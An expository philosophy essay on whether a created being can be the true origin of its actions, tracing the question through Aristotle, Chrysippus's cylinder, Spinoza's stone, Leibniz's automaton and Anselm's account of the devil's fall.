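# Can a created being be the origin of its own actions?

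## The question and the argument against self-originated action

The question is whether a being that was created by something else can be the true origin of its actions, or whether those actions begin with whatever created it. Theologians have asked this about God's creatures. The question also arises without a god, because every human being comes from parents and from a natural history that nobody chose.

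Suppose a woman of thirty leaves a well-paid job to train as a nurse, after thinking about it for a year with nobody pushing her. Her mother thinks the decision was always coming. Her daughter was soft-hearted from the start and grew up in a house with a sick grandmother who needed company, and her parents praised her for sitting with the old woman and never cared much about money. Mother and daughter could both have their facts right. The question is whether the decision still starts with the daughter once someone has traced it to things she got from other people.

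A *created agent* here is any being that acts and owes its existence to something else, whether a god, parents, a designer or nature. The nurse is a created agent, as is every other human being.

### Where an action begins

Aristotle gave the question its vocabulary. His word *archē*, translated as "principle" or "origin", means what a thing starts from. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he needs the word to identify voluntary acts, because people praise and blame one another for these acts and lawgivers must recognise them to assign honours and punishments.

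Aristotle defines voluntary action by first ruling out what makes an act involuntary. An act is involuntary if it is compelled, meaning that its origin lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when a wind or captors carry him off. An act is also involuntary if the person is ignorant of the particulars, which are who is acting, what he is doing, to whom, with what instrument and to what end. For example, a man who let off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked did not know what he was doing. Ignorance of how one ought to live is no excuse, and Aristotle counts it as wickedness. He concludes that a voluntary act has its origin in an agent who knows the particular circumstances.

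Aristotle's standard for voluntary action is easy to meet. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never do it in calm weather, yet Aristotle classes the act as more voluntary than not, because what moves the captain's limbs at that moment is in the captain. He counts the acts of children and animals as voluntary too. He also considers the claim that pleasant and noble things compel people from outside. He answers that every act would then be compulsory, since everyone acts for the sake of such things, and that it is absurd to take credit for one's noble acts while blaming pleasure for the base ones. So a person can be attracted by something outside him and still be the origin of his act.

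If animals and small children pass the test, an inner origin cannot be all that blame requires. Hämäläinen (2017), in *The Modern Problem with the Power of Agency*, concludes that choice, specifically the choosing of ends, is what opens an act to moral assessment in Aristotle, and that having its origin in the agent is not. That goes a little too far. Aristotle defends doubled penalties for drunken offenders on the ground that the origin was in the man, who had the power not to get drunk. An inner origin looks necessary for blame, then, even if it is not enough. (Aristotle also ties choice to means and leaves ends to wish, which sits awkwardly with Hämäläinen's phrasing.)

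The comparison in the *Ethics* that matters most for created agents is in the fifth chapter of the same book, where Aristotle calls a man the "begetter of his actions as of children". Every father has a father himself, but nobody concludes that the grandfather is the child's real father. So if the comparison holds, an agent can beget an action even though something else begot the agent. Aristotle does not draw that inference himself. The comparison also has a limit, because anyone asking where the family line started would have to look further back than the father.

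Aristotle anticipates the objection in a form close to the mother's story. People pursue what appears good to them, and how things appear depends on their character, so perhaps one must be born with the ability to see what is good. He replies that character comes from practice. People become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by drinking, just as athletes become fit by training. An unjust man may now be unable to stop being unjust, but he is like someone who cannot call back a stone he has thrown, though it was in his power to throw it. Aristotle adds that even if nature fixed everyone's ends, the bad man would still contribute something in his actions, just as the good man does, so vice would be as voluntary as virtue.

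The reply works well against a grown man who blames his laziness on his lazy habits, but less well against someone who asks why a person first cheated, since a boy who cheats at seven already has a temperament and a household that could explain it. Aristotle says only that people are "somehow partly responsible" for their states of character. He grants that they control only the beginning of such a state and don't notice its gradual growth, as with an illness.

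### The limits on self-motion

Aristotle is much stricter in the *Physics*, because in book VIII he wants to show that motion has always existed. Animals look like counterexamples. An animal stands still and then walks off, and nothing seems to have pushed it. An opponent may argue that if motion can begin from nothing in an animal, it could have begun from nothing in the universe. Aristotle therefore has to deny that animals are absolute beginnings of motion, and he does so in two ways.

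The more abstract argument, from Aristotle's *Physics* VIII.5, is that nothing can move itself as a whole. Whatever produces a change already has the feature it produces, as when something hot heats something else, while whatever undergoes the change has that feature only potentially. A thing that moved itself as a whole would therefore be hot and not hot in the same respect, or would teach and learn the same lesson at once. So every self-mover must have one part that imparts the motion without undergoing it and another part that undergoes it, and the whole moves itself only because it contains both.

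In animals the dividing line is between soul and body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), the animal perceives something it desires and its body heats up, or chills if the thing is painful. This reaction is the bodily side of desire, and it sets off further processes that move the limbs. Strictly speaking, the first mover in the series is the animal's awareness of the object, not the object itself. So the starting point is inside the animal, though only barely, since in the simplest cases the awareness is of something outside it.

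Aristotle's other argument further limits the sense in which animals originate their own motion. Some part of an animal is always in motion, even when the animal rests, and its surroundings may cause that inner motion. These inner motions stir intellect or appetite, which then moves the whole animal. For example, animals sleep while they digest food, then wake and move about when the nourishment spreads through the body, so the first origin of their movement is outside them. Aristotle concludes that animals do move themselves from place to place, but that this motion "is not strictly originated by them".

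These texts appear to conflict. In *Physics* VIII.5, a stick moves a stone, a hand moves the stick, a man moves the hand, and the chain stops with him. In VIII.6, the chain continues past the man to the food he has eaten. The likeliest way to reconcile them is that they answer different questions. A lawgiver wants to know whose act it was, and according to the *Ethics* he should stop at the person who knew what he was doing. A physicist wants to know whether the motion could have started in that person with nothing before it, and for Aristotle it could not. The nurse's decision can therefore originate in her in the lawgiver's sense but not in the physicist's. Aristotle does not settle whether the lawgiver's sense is enough to make her the author of her life in the way she takes herself to be.

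### The argument from production

Pressing that point requires a stronger notion than Aristotle's. An *ultimate source* of an act is an origin whose causing of the act does not trace back entirely to things outside it. The nurse could therefore be an ultimate source even if the grandmother's illness influenced her a great deal, provided that something in her deciding does not trace back to the grandmother, the parents, her genes or anything else outside her.

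The *argument from production* concludes that no created agent is ever an ultimate source. Its materials are old, but this arrangement of them in four steps is this reference's own:

1. A produced being has its existence, its nature and its powers from its producer.
2. What it does follows from its nature, its powers and its circumstances.
3. What follows wholly from things received from outside has its ultimate source outside.
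4. So no produced being is the ultimate source of its acts.

Step 1 is hard to dispute if "nature" means the nature a being starts out with. The producer need not be one person, or a person at all, and need not have intended anything.

Step 2 is stronger than it looks. It has to claim that the agent's nature, powers and circumstances are together enough to yield the act, not just that they make it possible or likely, because step 3 applies only to what follows *wholly* from things received. Step 2 also has to cover circumstances and habits that the agent brought about herself. The nurse chose to volunteer at a hospice at twenty, and that hardened her resolve. But that choice was also something she did, so step 2 applies to it, and then to whatever earlier choices shaped it. Tracing these choices back eventually leads to a child who had no hand in her own temperament or surroundings. Aristotle's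 appeal to practice makes this regress longer but does not end it. A being could end it by being the *cause of itself* (*causa sui*), that is, by bringing about its own existence or nature, but step 1 rules that out for the starting nature of anything produced.

The argument depends most on step 3, which a comparison with a river makes intuitive. If all the river's water came from a spring in the hills, no stretch lower down is the source of that water. But the comparison may be misleading, because a riverbed exists before the water reaches it, whereas the nurse did not exist before she had a nature. So it is not obvious that her nature came to *her* from outside, as water comes to a riverbed.

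### Existing, acting, and having only one way to act

The argument draws a conclusion about a being's acts from a fact about how that being came to exist. People can easily confuse three kinds of dependence when they reason this way.

The nurse's parents caused her to exist, but that alone does not determine what she does at thirty. Tamburro (2014) likewise argues in *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints* that a person cannot be responsible for her own birth, or perhaps for having the potential to sin, but that turning that potential into an actual sin is within her power.

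By contrast, an agent is caused to act when something outside the agent helps to bring about a particular act, as when a friend's remark about nursing school prompts the nurse to apply. Such a cause can contribute without deciding the outcome, since she could have heard the remark and done nothing. It also differs from force. In Tamburro's example of force, Tom is cutting his steak when Harry grabs his arm and drives the knife into Dick, so the stabbing is Harry's act even though Tom's arm moved.

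An agent is determined to act when what came before leaves only one thing for her to do. *Determinism* is the more general thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this means that, given the way things are at a time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. The entry distinguishes determinism from Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which has no tie to physical laws and holds that everything has a sufficient reason for being as it is. The difference matters for step 2 because determinism is only one way of making that step true. If a creator decreed every act one by one, step 2 would also be true, since nothing would be left for the agent to settle even if the laws of nature left many things open.

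A person can depend on something else for her existence even if nothing determined her acts. She can also act under many influences that, even combined, leave her more than one option. In the argument from production, only step 2 connects her existence to her acts.

The oldest dispute in this area is whether determination excludes freedom. *Compatibilism* is the view that free and responsible action is possible even if determinism is true. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* puts it, people could learn tomorrow that determinism is true and they might still have free will. The entry's current edition cautions that many writers now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility alone. *Libertarianism*, which here is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free action is incompatible with determinism and that some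 actions are free.

Tamburro likens a creature in a determined world to Tom with Harry's hand on his arm, with God or the past in Harry's place. Compatibilists reject the likeness because Harry bypassed everything Tom wanted and thought, whereas a determined nurse still deliberates for a year, and her deliberation is one of the causes of what she does. Some opponents of compatibilism object that determinism takes away the agent's alternatives, and others that it puts the source of her acts outside her. The argument from production is a version of the second objection.

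### Four ways to respond

*Autonomy* means self-government, or acting on motives and principles that count as one's own. Nobody thinks this requires freedom from influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) grants that everything people do is a response to past and present circumstances they do not control. It holds that a theory of autonomy must distinguish influences that undermine self-government, such as brainwashing, from those that merely play a part in it. Anyone who wants to keep some form of autonomy for created agents, or knowingly give it up, has four options.

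Libertarians deny step 2. They hold that the nurse's nature, powers and circumstances left it open whether she would go or stay, and that she settled it. Some of them appeal to *agent causation*, in which an event is caused by the agent as a whole and not by events or states within her. Breaking the chain of causes is not enough, because if chance alone led her to choose nursing, the decision did not come wholly from her parents, but it did not come from her either. Anyone who denies step 2 has to explain what her settling it consists in.

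One can deny step 3 and say the tracing should stop at the agent, because a being's nature is not something outside it, however it came to have that nature. The begetting comparison and the trouble with the riverbed both give this reply some support. But the reply is harder to accept when the producer has plans, because if a being's nature is its own no matter where it came from, then a being that somebody built to do one particular deed seems to be as much the source of that deed as anyone ever is of anything.

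A more modest response is to accept the conclusion but deny that autonomy needs an ultimate source. The accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherentist hold that a person governs herself when her motive fits her own standpoint on what she is doing, wherever that standpoint came from. The nurse easily counts as self-governing on this view. So does an addict who has no objection to his addiction, which many people find hard to accept. Adding further conditions, such as that the agent can respond to reasons, excludes some of these cases. But since defenders of this view accept that all of an agent's motives have outside sources, they can't object to brainwashing merely because it comes from outside, and need a different objection.

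One can also accept the conclusion and give up autonomy. Anyone who grants the first three steps and thinks that self-government requires an ultimate source ends up here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes incompatibilist accounts on which mind control is just a conspicuous example of what happens whenever causes beyond a person's control determine her motives. The view is consistent, but it leaves the nurse no more autonomous than a woman blackmailed into nursing school, and there is plainly some difference between them. Aristotle's remark about lawgivers suggests one. Nobody tries to persuade people out of feeling hot or hungry, but rewards and penalties do change what people choose to do. Someone who has given up autonomy can accept this, because a created agent can respond to reward and punishment whether or not it is the ultimate source of anything.

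## Chrysippus's cylinder and Spinoza's stone: acting from a nature one was given

Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, accepted more of the argument from production than most people who reject its conclusion. He held that everything happens by fate, meaning an unbroken order of causes going back for ever, and that people's characters are part of this order. But he also held that people's actions are in their own power and that people deserve blame for the bad ones. None of his books survives, so we know his defence mainly from two Romans, Cicero in *On Fate* and, about two centuries later, Gellius in *Noctes Atticae* (translated in 1927).

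### The cylinder

Cicero first gives the objection Chrysippus had to answer. If everything happens by fate, everything has an earlier cause, including a person's desires and whatever she accepts or does as a result. But if the cause of a desire is not in her, neither the desire nor anything that follows from it is in her power. Nobody could then justly praise or punish anyone.

Chrysippus answered with the example of a cylinder and a spinning top. Neither moves until somebody pushes it. The cylinder then rolls and the top spins, because their shapes differ. The push starts the cylinder moving but does not give it the capacity to roll.

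The push stands for an *impression*, which is the Stoics' word for the way something strikes the mind. The shape stands for the person's character. The rolling stands for *assent*, in which the mind accepts the impression, and for the action that follows. Suppose a friend tells the nurse and her sister that a nursing school nearby wants applicants. The nurse applies, and the sister has forgotten about it by evening. The friend did the same thing to both women, so Chrysippus would trace the difference to the women themselves. (Gellius's version puts the cylinder on a steep slope, which is slightly awkward, because the slope then does some of the work and nothing in the explanation corresponds to it.)

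Cicero reports the theory of causes behind the example. A "perfect and principal" cause produces its effect by its own power. An "auxiliary and proximate" cause triggers an effect and may be necessary for it, but is not enough to produce it. Assent always needs an impression, so it has an earlier cause, as fate requires. But the impression is only an auxiliary cause. Chrysippus concedes that if the outside causes were principal, his opponents would be right and assent would not be in anyone's power.

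Chrysippus gave a related answer to the "idle argument", an ancient puzzle about fate. On this argument, if a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so calling one is pointless. He replied that events are often fated together. Laius, for example, cannot have been fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with a woman. If the patient recovers because the doctor came, then calling the doctor was fated too. Likewise, the nurse's year of thinking was not pointless, even if its outcome was fated.

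### Where the shape came from

Gellius's report shows that Chrysippus thought fate shapes people's characters as well as supplying the outside pushes, though Cicero's wording could suggest that it supplies only the pushes. Chrysippus says in Gellius that minds nature made well withstand outside pressure easily, while rough and uneducated ones go wrong under hardly any, and that this too belongs to fate. On the reading that Magrin (2011) describes as the usual one today, assents are in our power because they depend on the qualities of our own minds, and those qualities have predetermined causes such as family, education and past experience. The nurse's mother could accept both Chrysippus's claim about minds and this reading of him.

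Chrysippus therefore grants that the nurse received her nature and that her decision follows from it and from her circumstances. He denies step 3, which places the source of such a decision outside her. The decision is hers because it came about through her nature, wherever that nature came from. Gellius adds that Chrysippus would not listen to wrongdoers who used fate as an excuse. People blame a lazy man for his laziness, and it is still his after he has explained how he got it.

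Chrysippus may have been claiming less than this suggests. Ferreira argues that he changed what "in our power" means, requiring only that the agent be a self-sufficient cause, whereas his opponents required ultimate origination. On this reading, Chrysippus could admit that nobody is the ultimate source of their actions and deny that responsibility requires this. Ferreira thinks Chrysippus's idea of just punishment changed too, from retribution to reform. If so, his account leaves open whether a criminal deserves to suffer.

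The cylinder is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two objects given the same push can move differently because of their shapes, but two identical cylinders can also move differently because they are pushed in different directions. And if one workshop makes cylinders and another makes tops, the workshops explain why one's products roll and the other's spin. So shape can explain the difference in one comparison without being the ultimate origin of the motion.

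Pierre Bayle, a French philosopher whose *Dictionary* began to appear in 1696, objected that a craftsman gave the cylinder its shape, so by the same reasoning a bad character traces back to God. Forman explains this objection in *Leibniz and the Stoics* and notes that no surviving ancient source raises it against the cylinder example, although Plutarch had complained more generally that Stoic fate makes God the cause of all evil.

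Elsewhere in *On Fate*, Cicero makes an argument that could serve as a reply. He says that a cause is what brings a thing about, and that many things that come before an event do not cause it. Hecuba gave birth to Paris, but she did not cause the deaths of the Trojans. Otherwise a well-dressed traveller would be the cause of his own robbery. Giving birth to Paris was not enough to bring about the fall of Troy, which is why it seems wrong to blame Hecuba for it. The argument is less help to Chrysippus, because in his universe the whole state of the world at Paris's birth was enough, and step 3 is about everything an agent received, taken together. Cicero himself concluded that Chrysippus had tried to find a compromise and ended up supporting necessity against his will.

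### Fire, stones and rational assent

If acting through its own nature is enough to make a thing the origin of its actions, it is not obvious why only people and animals should qualify. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias* dates to the late second and early third century AD, attacks a later Stoic theory in his treatise *On Fate*. The theory differs from Chrysippus's but shares its main idea, that fate works through the nature of each thing. A stone falls because it is heavy, and an animal moves by impulse. Alexander objects that if this puts an animal's movement in its power, then falling should be in the power of the stone and heating in the power of fire. The Stoics themselves did not believe this. Aristotle had given a reason for denying it in the *Physics*: whatever can make itself walk can also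 make itself stop, but fire cannot choose to go down.

The Stoics reply that human action requires assent, which is a rational power. Fire does not take anything to be true, but an adult can notice that a drink looks good and still refuse to accept that drinking it would be good. Forman reads the cylinder as a reminder that nobody is forced to respond foolishly to an impression, and that people remain foolish only because they keep assenting to false ones. He adds that it would be paradoxical to complain that our own values are forced on us.

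Alexander agreed that reason matters. He thought that even an animal acts voluntarily when it yields unforced to an impression, but that an act is in our power only if it comes from rational judgement. He objected that the Stoics kept reason but left it with no use, because deliberation would be pointless for a being that could reach only one conclusion. The Stoics' answer about the doctor is a good reply here too. Someone adding up a bill can reach only one correct total, but she still has to do the sum to get it.

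So the appeal to reason separates the nurse from the fire, but it barely affects step 3, because she got her reason, and her habits of using it, from the same places as the rest of her nature. The Stoics still need to say why a reasoning nature is the agent's own in a way that a burning nature is not the fire's. One possible answer is that fire has no view of itself, whereas the nurse can consider her soft-heartedness and approve of it or try to harden herself, so there is someone to whom it can belong or seem foreign.

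### Spinoza's stone

Baruch Spinoza used a stone to argue the opposite case. In 1674 he wrote to G. H. Schuller (Letter 58 in modern editions) to answer objections that Schuller had passed on from Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a German nobleman. Spinoza asks his reader to imagine that a stone, still moving after something has struck it, can think and knows that it is trying as hard as it can to keep moving. Because the stone is aware of its own effort and of nothing before it, it would believe that it was completely free and was moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza says people believe they are free for the same reason, since they know what they desire but not what made them desire it. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk man thinks he freely says what he will later regret.

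Chrysippus's cylinder and Spinoza's stone are in nearly the same physical situation once the push is over. Chrysippus holds that the cylinder now moves by its own force and nature, but Spinoza calls the stone's motion constrained. They differ because Spinoza has a much stricter standard for freedom. He defines a free thing as one that exists and acts "solely by the necessity of its own nature". A free thing in this sense need not be able to act otherwise. For Spinoza, everything God does is necessary, and God is free because only God's own nature makes it necessary.

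No finite thing fully meets this definition. To exist by the necessity of its own nature, a thing would have to be the cause of itself, and the nurse exists because of her parents. Nor is she the sole cause of her actions. In the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that a finite thing acts only when another finite thing determines it to, which in turn needs another, and so on without end. He does allow that a person is active to the extent that her nature alone can explain what she does, and he thinks this happens when she acts from understanding. But other things always act on her too, because she is part of nature. Spinoza thus accepts every step of the argument from production and exempts only God, because nothing produced God.

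The thinking stone supports only part of this. It gives a good reason not to treat the feeling of freedom as proof of freedom, because the stone would have that feeling too. But the stone's thinking has no effect on its motion, whereas the nurse would still be in her old job if she had never thought about leaving. The drunk man suits Spinoza's purpose better, since his desires do make him talk. Even so, Spinoza needs a further argument to get from a drunk man to a woman who made up her mind sober over a year. His argument is that outside causes determine every finite thing, and the example gives a doubter no reason to accept that.

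Spinoza granted what Chrysippus most needed when he told Schuller that people are sometimes quite unconstrained, if "constrained" means acting against one's will. He denied only that they ever act without necessity. He answered the worry that necessity would excuse wickedness by saying that wicked people are no less dangerous for being wicked by necessity. That is a reason to guard against them, but not obviously a reason to blame them. Leibniz drew a similar line in the *Theodicy* (1710). He observed that people punish dogs and horses with much success, so even if every human act were absolutely necessary, it would make sense to punish people to correct or deter them. Only punishment meant as satisfaction for the wrong itself seemed to him to require more freedom.

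### Leibniz's spiritual automaton

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted to give created beings more independence than Spinoza allowed them, while still holding that everything has a determining reason. He agreed that inner feeling proves little. A compass needle that enjoyed turning north, he wrote, would think it turned by itself because it could not perceive the magnetic matter that moved it. But he also held that the soul contains the principle of everything it does, and even of everything it undergoes. In his view, created substances never act on one another. Each one's states unfold from its own earlier states, and so he called the human soul a "spiritual automaton".

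Leibniz uses a mechanical servant to explain why things nevertheless seem to affect one another. Suppose a craftsman knew every order a master would give tomorrow, and built an automaton that would do the right thing at the right moment. The master would appear to command it, although his orders had no effect on it. Leibniz held that God matched souls and bodies in advance in this way, and he called this pre-established harmony. On this theory, the nurse is like a cylinder that no other created thing ever pushes. Her grandmother never had any effect on her, and her perceptions of a sick old woman arose from her own earlier states, in step with the illness.

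Producing everything from within is not enough to make an agent free, as Leibniz recognized. He held that every simple substance does this, including those without intelligence, but that only intelligent ones are free. He also required that a free act not be absolutely necessary. In his phrase, motives "incline without necessitating", even though the will is certain to follow the strongest inclination.

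A further problem arises because Leibniz includes what a soul undergoes among the things it produces from within. When Harry grabs Tom's arm and drives the knife into Dick, Tom's experience of the stabbing comes from within Tom just as Harry's comes from within Harry. We therefore cannot tell whose deed it was by asking whether the experience was produced internally. Leibniz has to draw the distinction differently, by saying that a soul acts so far as its thoughts are distinct and is acted on so far as they are confused. On this view, the deed is Harry's because his thoughts are distinct.

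Leibniz's independence also has one exception, God, who chose this world out of all possible worlds knowing that it contained the nurse and everything she would ever do. This raises Bayle's question about the craftsman again. Leibniz's unusual answer, in his discussion of Chrysippus in the *Theodicy*, is that God did not invent the natures of things. They are eternal possibilities in the divine understanding, like numbers and figures, and God only gives some of them existence. Leibniz compares creatures to laden boats carried by the same river current, with the heavier ones moving more slowly because of their loads. As Forman puts it, the cylinder's shape now stands for a possible being's essence and the push for God's act of making it actual. Leibniz in effect rejects half of step 1, since he holds that God gave the nurse her existence but did not make her nature.

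This does answer one complaint, that the nurse was given the wrong nature. If a being with a different nature would have been somebody else, God could not have given her a better one. The point also supports the earlier doubt about the riverbed, since the nurse never existed without a nature before receiving one.

But as an account of where her acts begin, this answer would excuse too many makers. A man who builds a bomb could say that its design was an eternal possibility and that he only gave it existence. Nobody would accept this, because choosing from all possible designs, knowing what each would do, gives him as much control over the result as inventing it would. Kant later compared the freedom of Leibniz's automaton to that of a turnspit, which also moves by itself once wound up. Recent philosophers have raised the same worry with stories about a designer who creates a person to get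 one particular deed done.

Leibniz could reply that God wanted the best world and not any particular sin. That may matter a good deal to whether God is to blame, but it does not make the nurse the author of her nature. She did not create her essence any more than God did, and she did not choose that it should exist. Leibniz can say that no other creature is the source of her actions. To make her their ultimate source, he would also have to show that her essence was already part of her when it was in God's understanding, before she existed.

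## Anselm's angel: a created will that causes its own choice

Chrysippus could explain why the nurse applied to nursing school and her sister did not by pointing to a difference in their characters. Christian theologians could not explain the devil's sin this way. In the traditional story, the devil was once a good angel, and he sinned while other angels did not. If his nature was worse than theirs, God made it worse, and the sin seems to be God's doing. If his nature was just as good, it cannot explain why he sinned and they did not.

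Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) took up this problem in *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue between a teacher and his student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury (1033—1109)* dates it to his time at the abbey of Bec, in Normandy, before he went to England. The devil is a clearer test case than the nurse, even for readers who don't believe in him. He had no parents, upbringing or earlier habits, so his first choice can be traced back only to God, while the nurse's decision can be traced back through her twenties to her childhood.

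### Augustine's two men

Anselm inherited the problem from Augustine (d. 430). In the chapters of *The City of God* printed as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*, Augustine asks for the *efficient cause* of the first evil will, meaning whatever brought it about by acting on it. He rejects every candidate. A good will cannot have caused it, because then goodness would be the cause of sin. Another evil will cannot have caused it, because the same question would arise about that earlier will. And the will cannot have been evil from eternity, because evil damages whatever it is in, so there must first have been something good to damage.

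Augustine considers whether something without a will could have caused the first evil will. He argues that it would have to be inferior to an angel, since anything equal or superior would have a good will of its own. But even an inferior thing, such as a beautiful body, is good in its own way, and he thinks a good thing cannot cause an evil will. He concludes that the first evil will had no efficient cause. Hoffmann (2020), in *Does Evil Have a Cause?*, reduces the argument to a dilemma: moral evil cannot come from a good will, and the first moral evil cannot come from a will that is already evil.

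The weak point in Augustine's argument is his claim that good things cannot cause evil. He praises fire as beautiful and useful while admitting that nothing is more destructive. He would answer that a burn is not a sin. That is true, but he gives no separate reason why a good thing could not produce a sin.

Augustine's next example doesn't need that claim. Two men of the same physical and moral constitution see the same beautiful body. One begins to desire it illicitly and the other restrains himself. The body can't explain the difference, because both men saw it, and neither can their flesh or temperaments, which are alike. Even if an evil spirit whispered to one of them, Augustine says, we can suppose that it tempted both equally. The man who gave in still consented by his own will, and all we can say about the difference is that he was willing and the other man was not.

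In Chrysippus's terms, two identical cylinders get the same push and only one rolls. Chrysippus would have said that this never happens, and so would Leibniz, who thought there is always a reason, perhaps too small to notice, why one man yields and the other does not. Augustine's example cannot prove Chrysippus and Leibniz wrong, because he stipulates that the men are alike. But it shows that anyone who wants to trace a sin to the sinner, and not to the way God made him, has to believe that two such men can choose differently.

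Augustine then says that the evil will has a *deficient* cause, since turning from a higher good to a lower one is a failure to do something. He compares looking for the cause of this failure to trying to see darkness or hear silence. He adds that wills can fail because God made them out of nothing. But God made all the angels out of nothing, so this explains how any of them could fall but not why the devil did. Later in the same book, Augustine suggests that the angels who stood firm may have had more help from God. If so, the difference between them and the devil comes from God.

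### An angel made in stages

Anselm's dialogue opens with St Paul's question, "What do you have that you did not receive?", which the teacher applies to angels as well as humans. According to the St Anselm Institute's *Anselm Fall of the Devil*, his position is that nothing has anything that did not come from God, and that God must also keep everything in being. This is a very strong statement of step 1 of the argument from production.

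The student points out that if the good angels persevered because God gave them perseverance, the devil presumably failed because God did not give it to him. The teacher answers that the devil's failure to accept perseverance is the reason God did not give it, and that the devil had both the will and the ability to accept it. This removes the inequality that Augustine had allowed, but the student can now ask why the devil did not accept.

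To prepare an answer, Anselm imagines in chapter 12 that God makes an angel in stages. At the first stage, the angel is ready to will but does not yet will anything. The teacher argues that it could not move itself to its first act of will, because whatever moves itself to will something must first will to do so, and this angel wills nothing. Its first act of will must therefore come from God.

The argument resembles Aristotle's in the *Physics* that a thing which has a feature only potentially cannot give itself that feature. Anselm uses "will" for the power of willing, for a lasting inclination towards something, and for a particular act of willing, and the argument also depends on keeping these senses apart. *Gradations of Volition in St. Anselm's Philosophical Psychology* counts four senses and matches them with Aristotle's four causes. At the first stage the angel has only the power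 of willing, which does nothing without an inclination.

In chapter 13, God gives the angel only one inclination, the will for happiness, which covers whatever the angel finds beneficial or pleasant. The angel cannot help wanting to be happy. The greater the happiness it can conceive, the more it wants that happiness, so it would want to be like God. If it could not get the higher goods, it would settle for low pleasures that suit animals. Anselm says such a will would not be unjust, because the angel could not will otherwise and what it wills is God's work.

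In chapter 14, Anselm repeats the experiment with the will for justice. He understands justice as keeping one's will right for the sake of its being right. An angel with only this inclination would always will what it ought to, but it would not be just, because it could will nothing else. The other angel was not unjust for the same reason. For an angel to be just or unjust, God therefore has to give it both inclinations. The will for justice can then restrain the will for happiness, so that the angel can either want more than it should or not.

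Anselm's view in these two chapters contradicts that of Chrysippus. The angel who wants only happiness acts from its own nature and without being forced, which was enough for Chrysippus to call an act one's own. Anselm says that the resulting will is God's doing because God gave the angel its single motive, which amounts to accepting step 3. Since he also accepts step 1, he has to reject step 2 and hold that an angel's nature, powers and circumstances do not together settle what it does, at least when happiness and justice conflict.

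The devil's choice was a choice of this kind. According to the teacher, he wanted some benefit that he did not yet have and ought not to have wanted at that time. Anselm admits that he does not know what it was. But in wanting it against God's will, the devil willed as though nobody were above him, and that belongs only to God. (One could say that the devil's sin was trying to be the ultimate source of his own will in every respect, when he could be so only in a small one.)

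In chapter 18, Anselm gives a surprisingly modest account of what the good angels achieved. A good angel made himself just in the sense that he could have thrown his justice away and did not. He added nothing to what God had given him, yet his justice came partly from himself. The nurse's case is similar. Her parents made her soft-hearted, but she had plenty of chances to become harder, and if she really could have taken them, she is partly responsible for still being soft-hearted at thirty. Aristotle had said much the same about character, but he did not claim that the earlier choices were open in Anselm's sense.

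### "Only because he willed"

In chapter 27, the student asks again why the devil abandoned justice, and the teacher says that he did so by willing what he ought not to. The student asks why he willed it. The teacher replies that nothing came before this will except the ability to have it, and that the ability does not explain it, because the good angels had the same ability and did not use it. When the student asks once more, the teacher answers that the devil willed only because he willed, and that nothing else drove or attracted his will. In the translation that *Gradations of Volition* quotes, this will is "its own efficient cause, so to speak, as well as its own effect".

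Augustine said that an evil will has no efficient cause, while Anselm says that it causes itself. The difference is partly verbal, since both deny that anything else produced it. But Augustine's explanation works only for evil choices, because it treats them as failures. Anselm's account must also cover the angels who stood firm, and they did not fail. Anselm also relies less on the idea that evil is a lack. Earlier in the dialogue, the student objects that a mere nothing could hardly be frightening or enslave anyone to passion. Williams concludes in *Be Anxious for Nothing* that little remains of the theory that evil is a lack once Anselm has answered these objections.

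The words "so to speak" matter because nothing can literally cause itself. A cause must exist to produce anything, and an act of will does not exist until it happens. Anselm probably means that no earlier act produced this one and that the angel who willed it was responsible for it.

Chapter 12 also seems to conflict with this account, because it says that a being that moves itself to will must first will to move itself. If the devil's choice needed an earlier act of will, that act would need another, and the series would never begin. But chapter 12 concerns an angel that wills nothing at all, while the devil in chapter 27 already wants happiness and justice, and those motives came from God. He therefore doesn't have to start willing, only to let one of these desires give way to the other.

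When Anselm answers "because he willed," he denies certain explanations, such as a push from outside or a hidden flaw in the devil's nature, so he isn't simply refusing to answer. He can also say that the devil wanted the benefit because he wanted to be happy. Similarly, if the nurse says that she left her job because she wanted to look after people, she has explained why she left. If she had stayed, "because I wanted to be secure" would have explained that too. But neither motive explains why she left rather than stayed, since she had both all along. "Because he willed" is Anselm's reply to this second kind of question, and it doesn't explain why the devil chose one option over the other.

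Wood, in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, distinguishes two problems about the devil's choice. What he calls the hard problem is how the choice could be both free and morally significant. The harder problem, which he thinks Anselm's readers have paid too little attention to, is how the choice could have seemed reasonable to the devil. Suppose someone could have a fortune or a piece of cake, and takes the cake. It would not help much to hear that she was free to choose, because we would want to know what she was thinking. The devil's choice seems even stranger, because he gave up happiness with God, and angels are supposed to be very intelligent.

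Anselm makes the devil's choice somewhat less strange. In the chapters before the student's last question, he argues that the devil knew he ought not to want what he wanted, but did not know that God would punish him for it. Nobody had sinned before, so the devil had no example to learn from. He might even have thought that God was too good to condemn his own creature. From the devil's point of view, the choice was more like taking a risk he badly misjudged than like choosing cake over a fortune.

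Wood goes further and models the first sin with the theory economists use to describe how consumers rank combinations of goods. He aims to show that the choice could have been free, morally significant, and rational from the devil's own point of view. A model like this can make the devil's choice intelligible, but it can't easily explain why the good angels chose differently. If the angels started with different preferences, God presumably gave them those preferences, so the difference between the angels is God's doing. If they had the same preferences, the model fits both choices and doesn't explain why an angel made one rather than the other.

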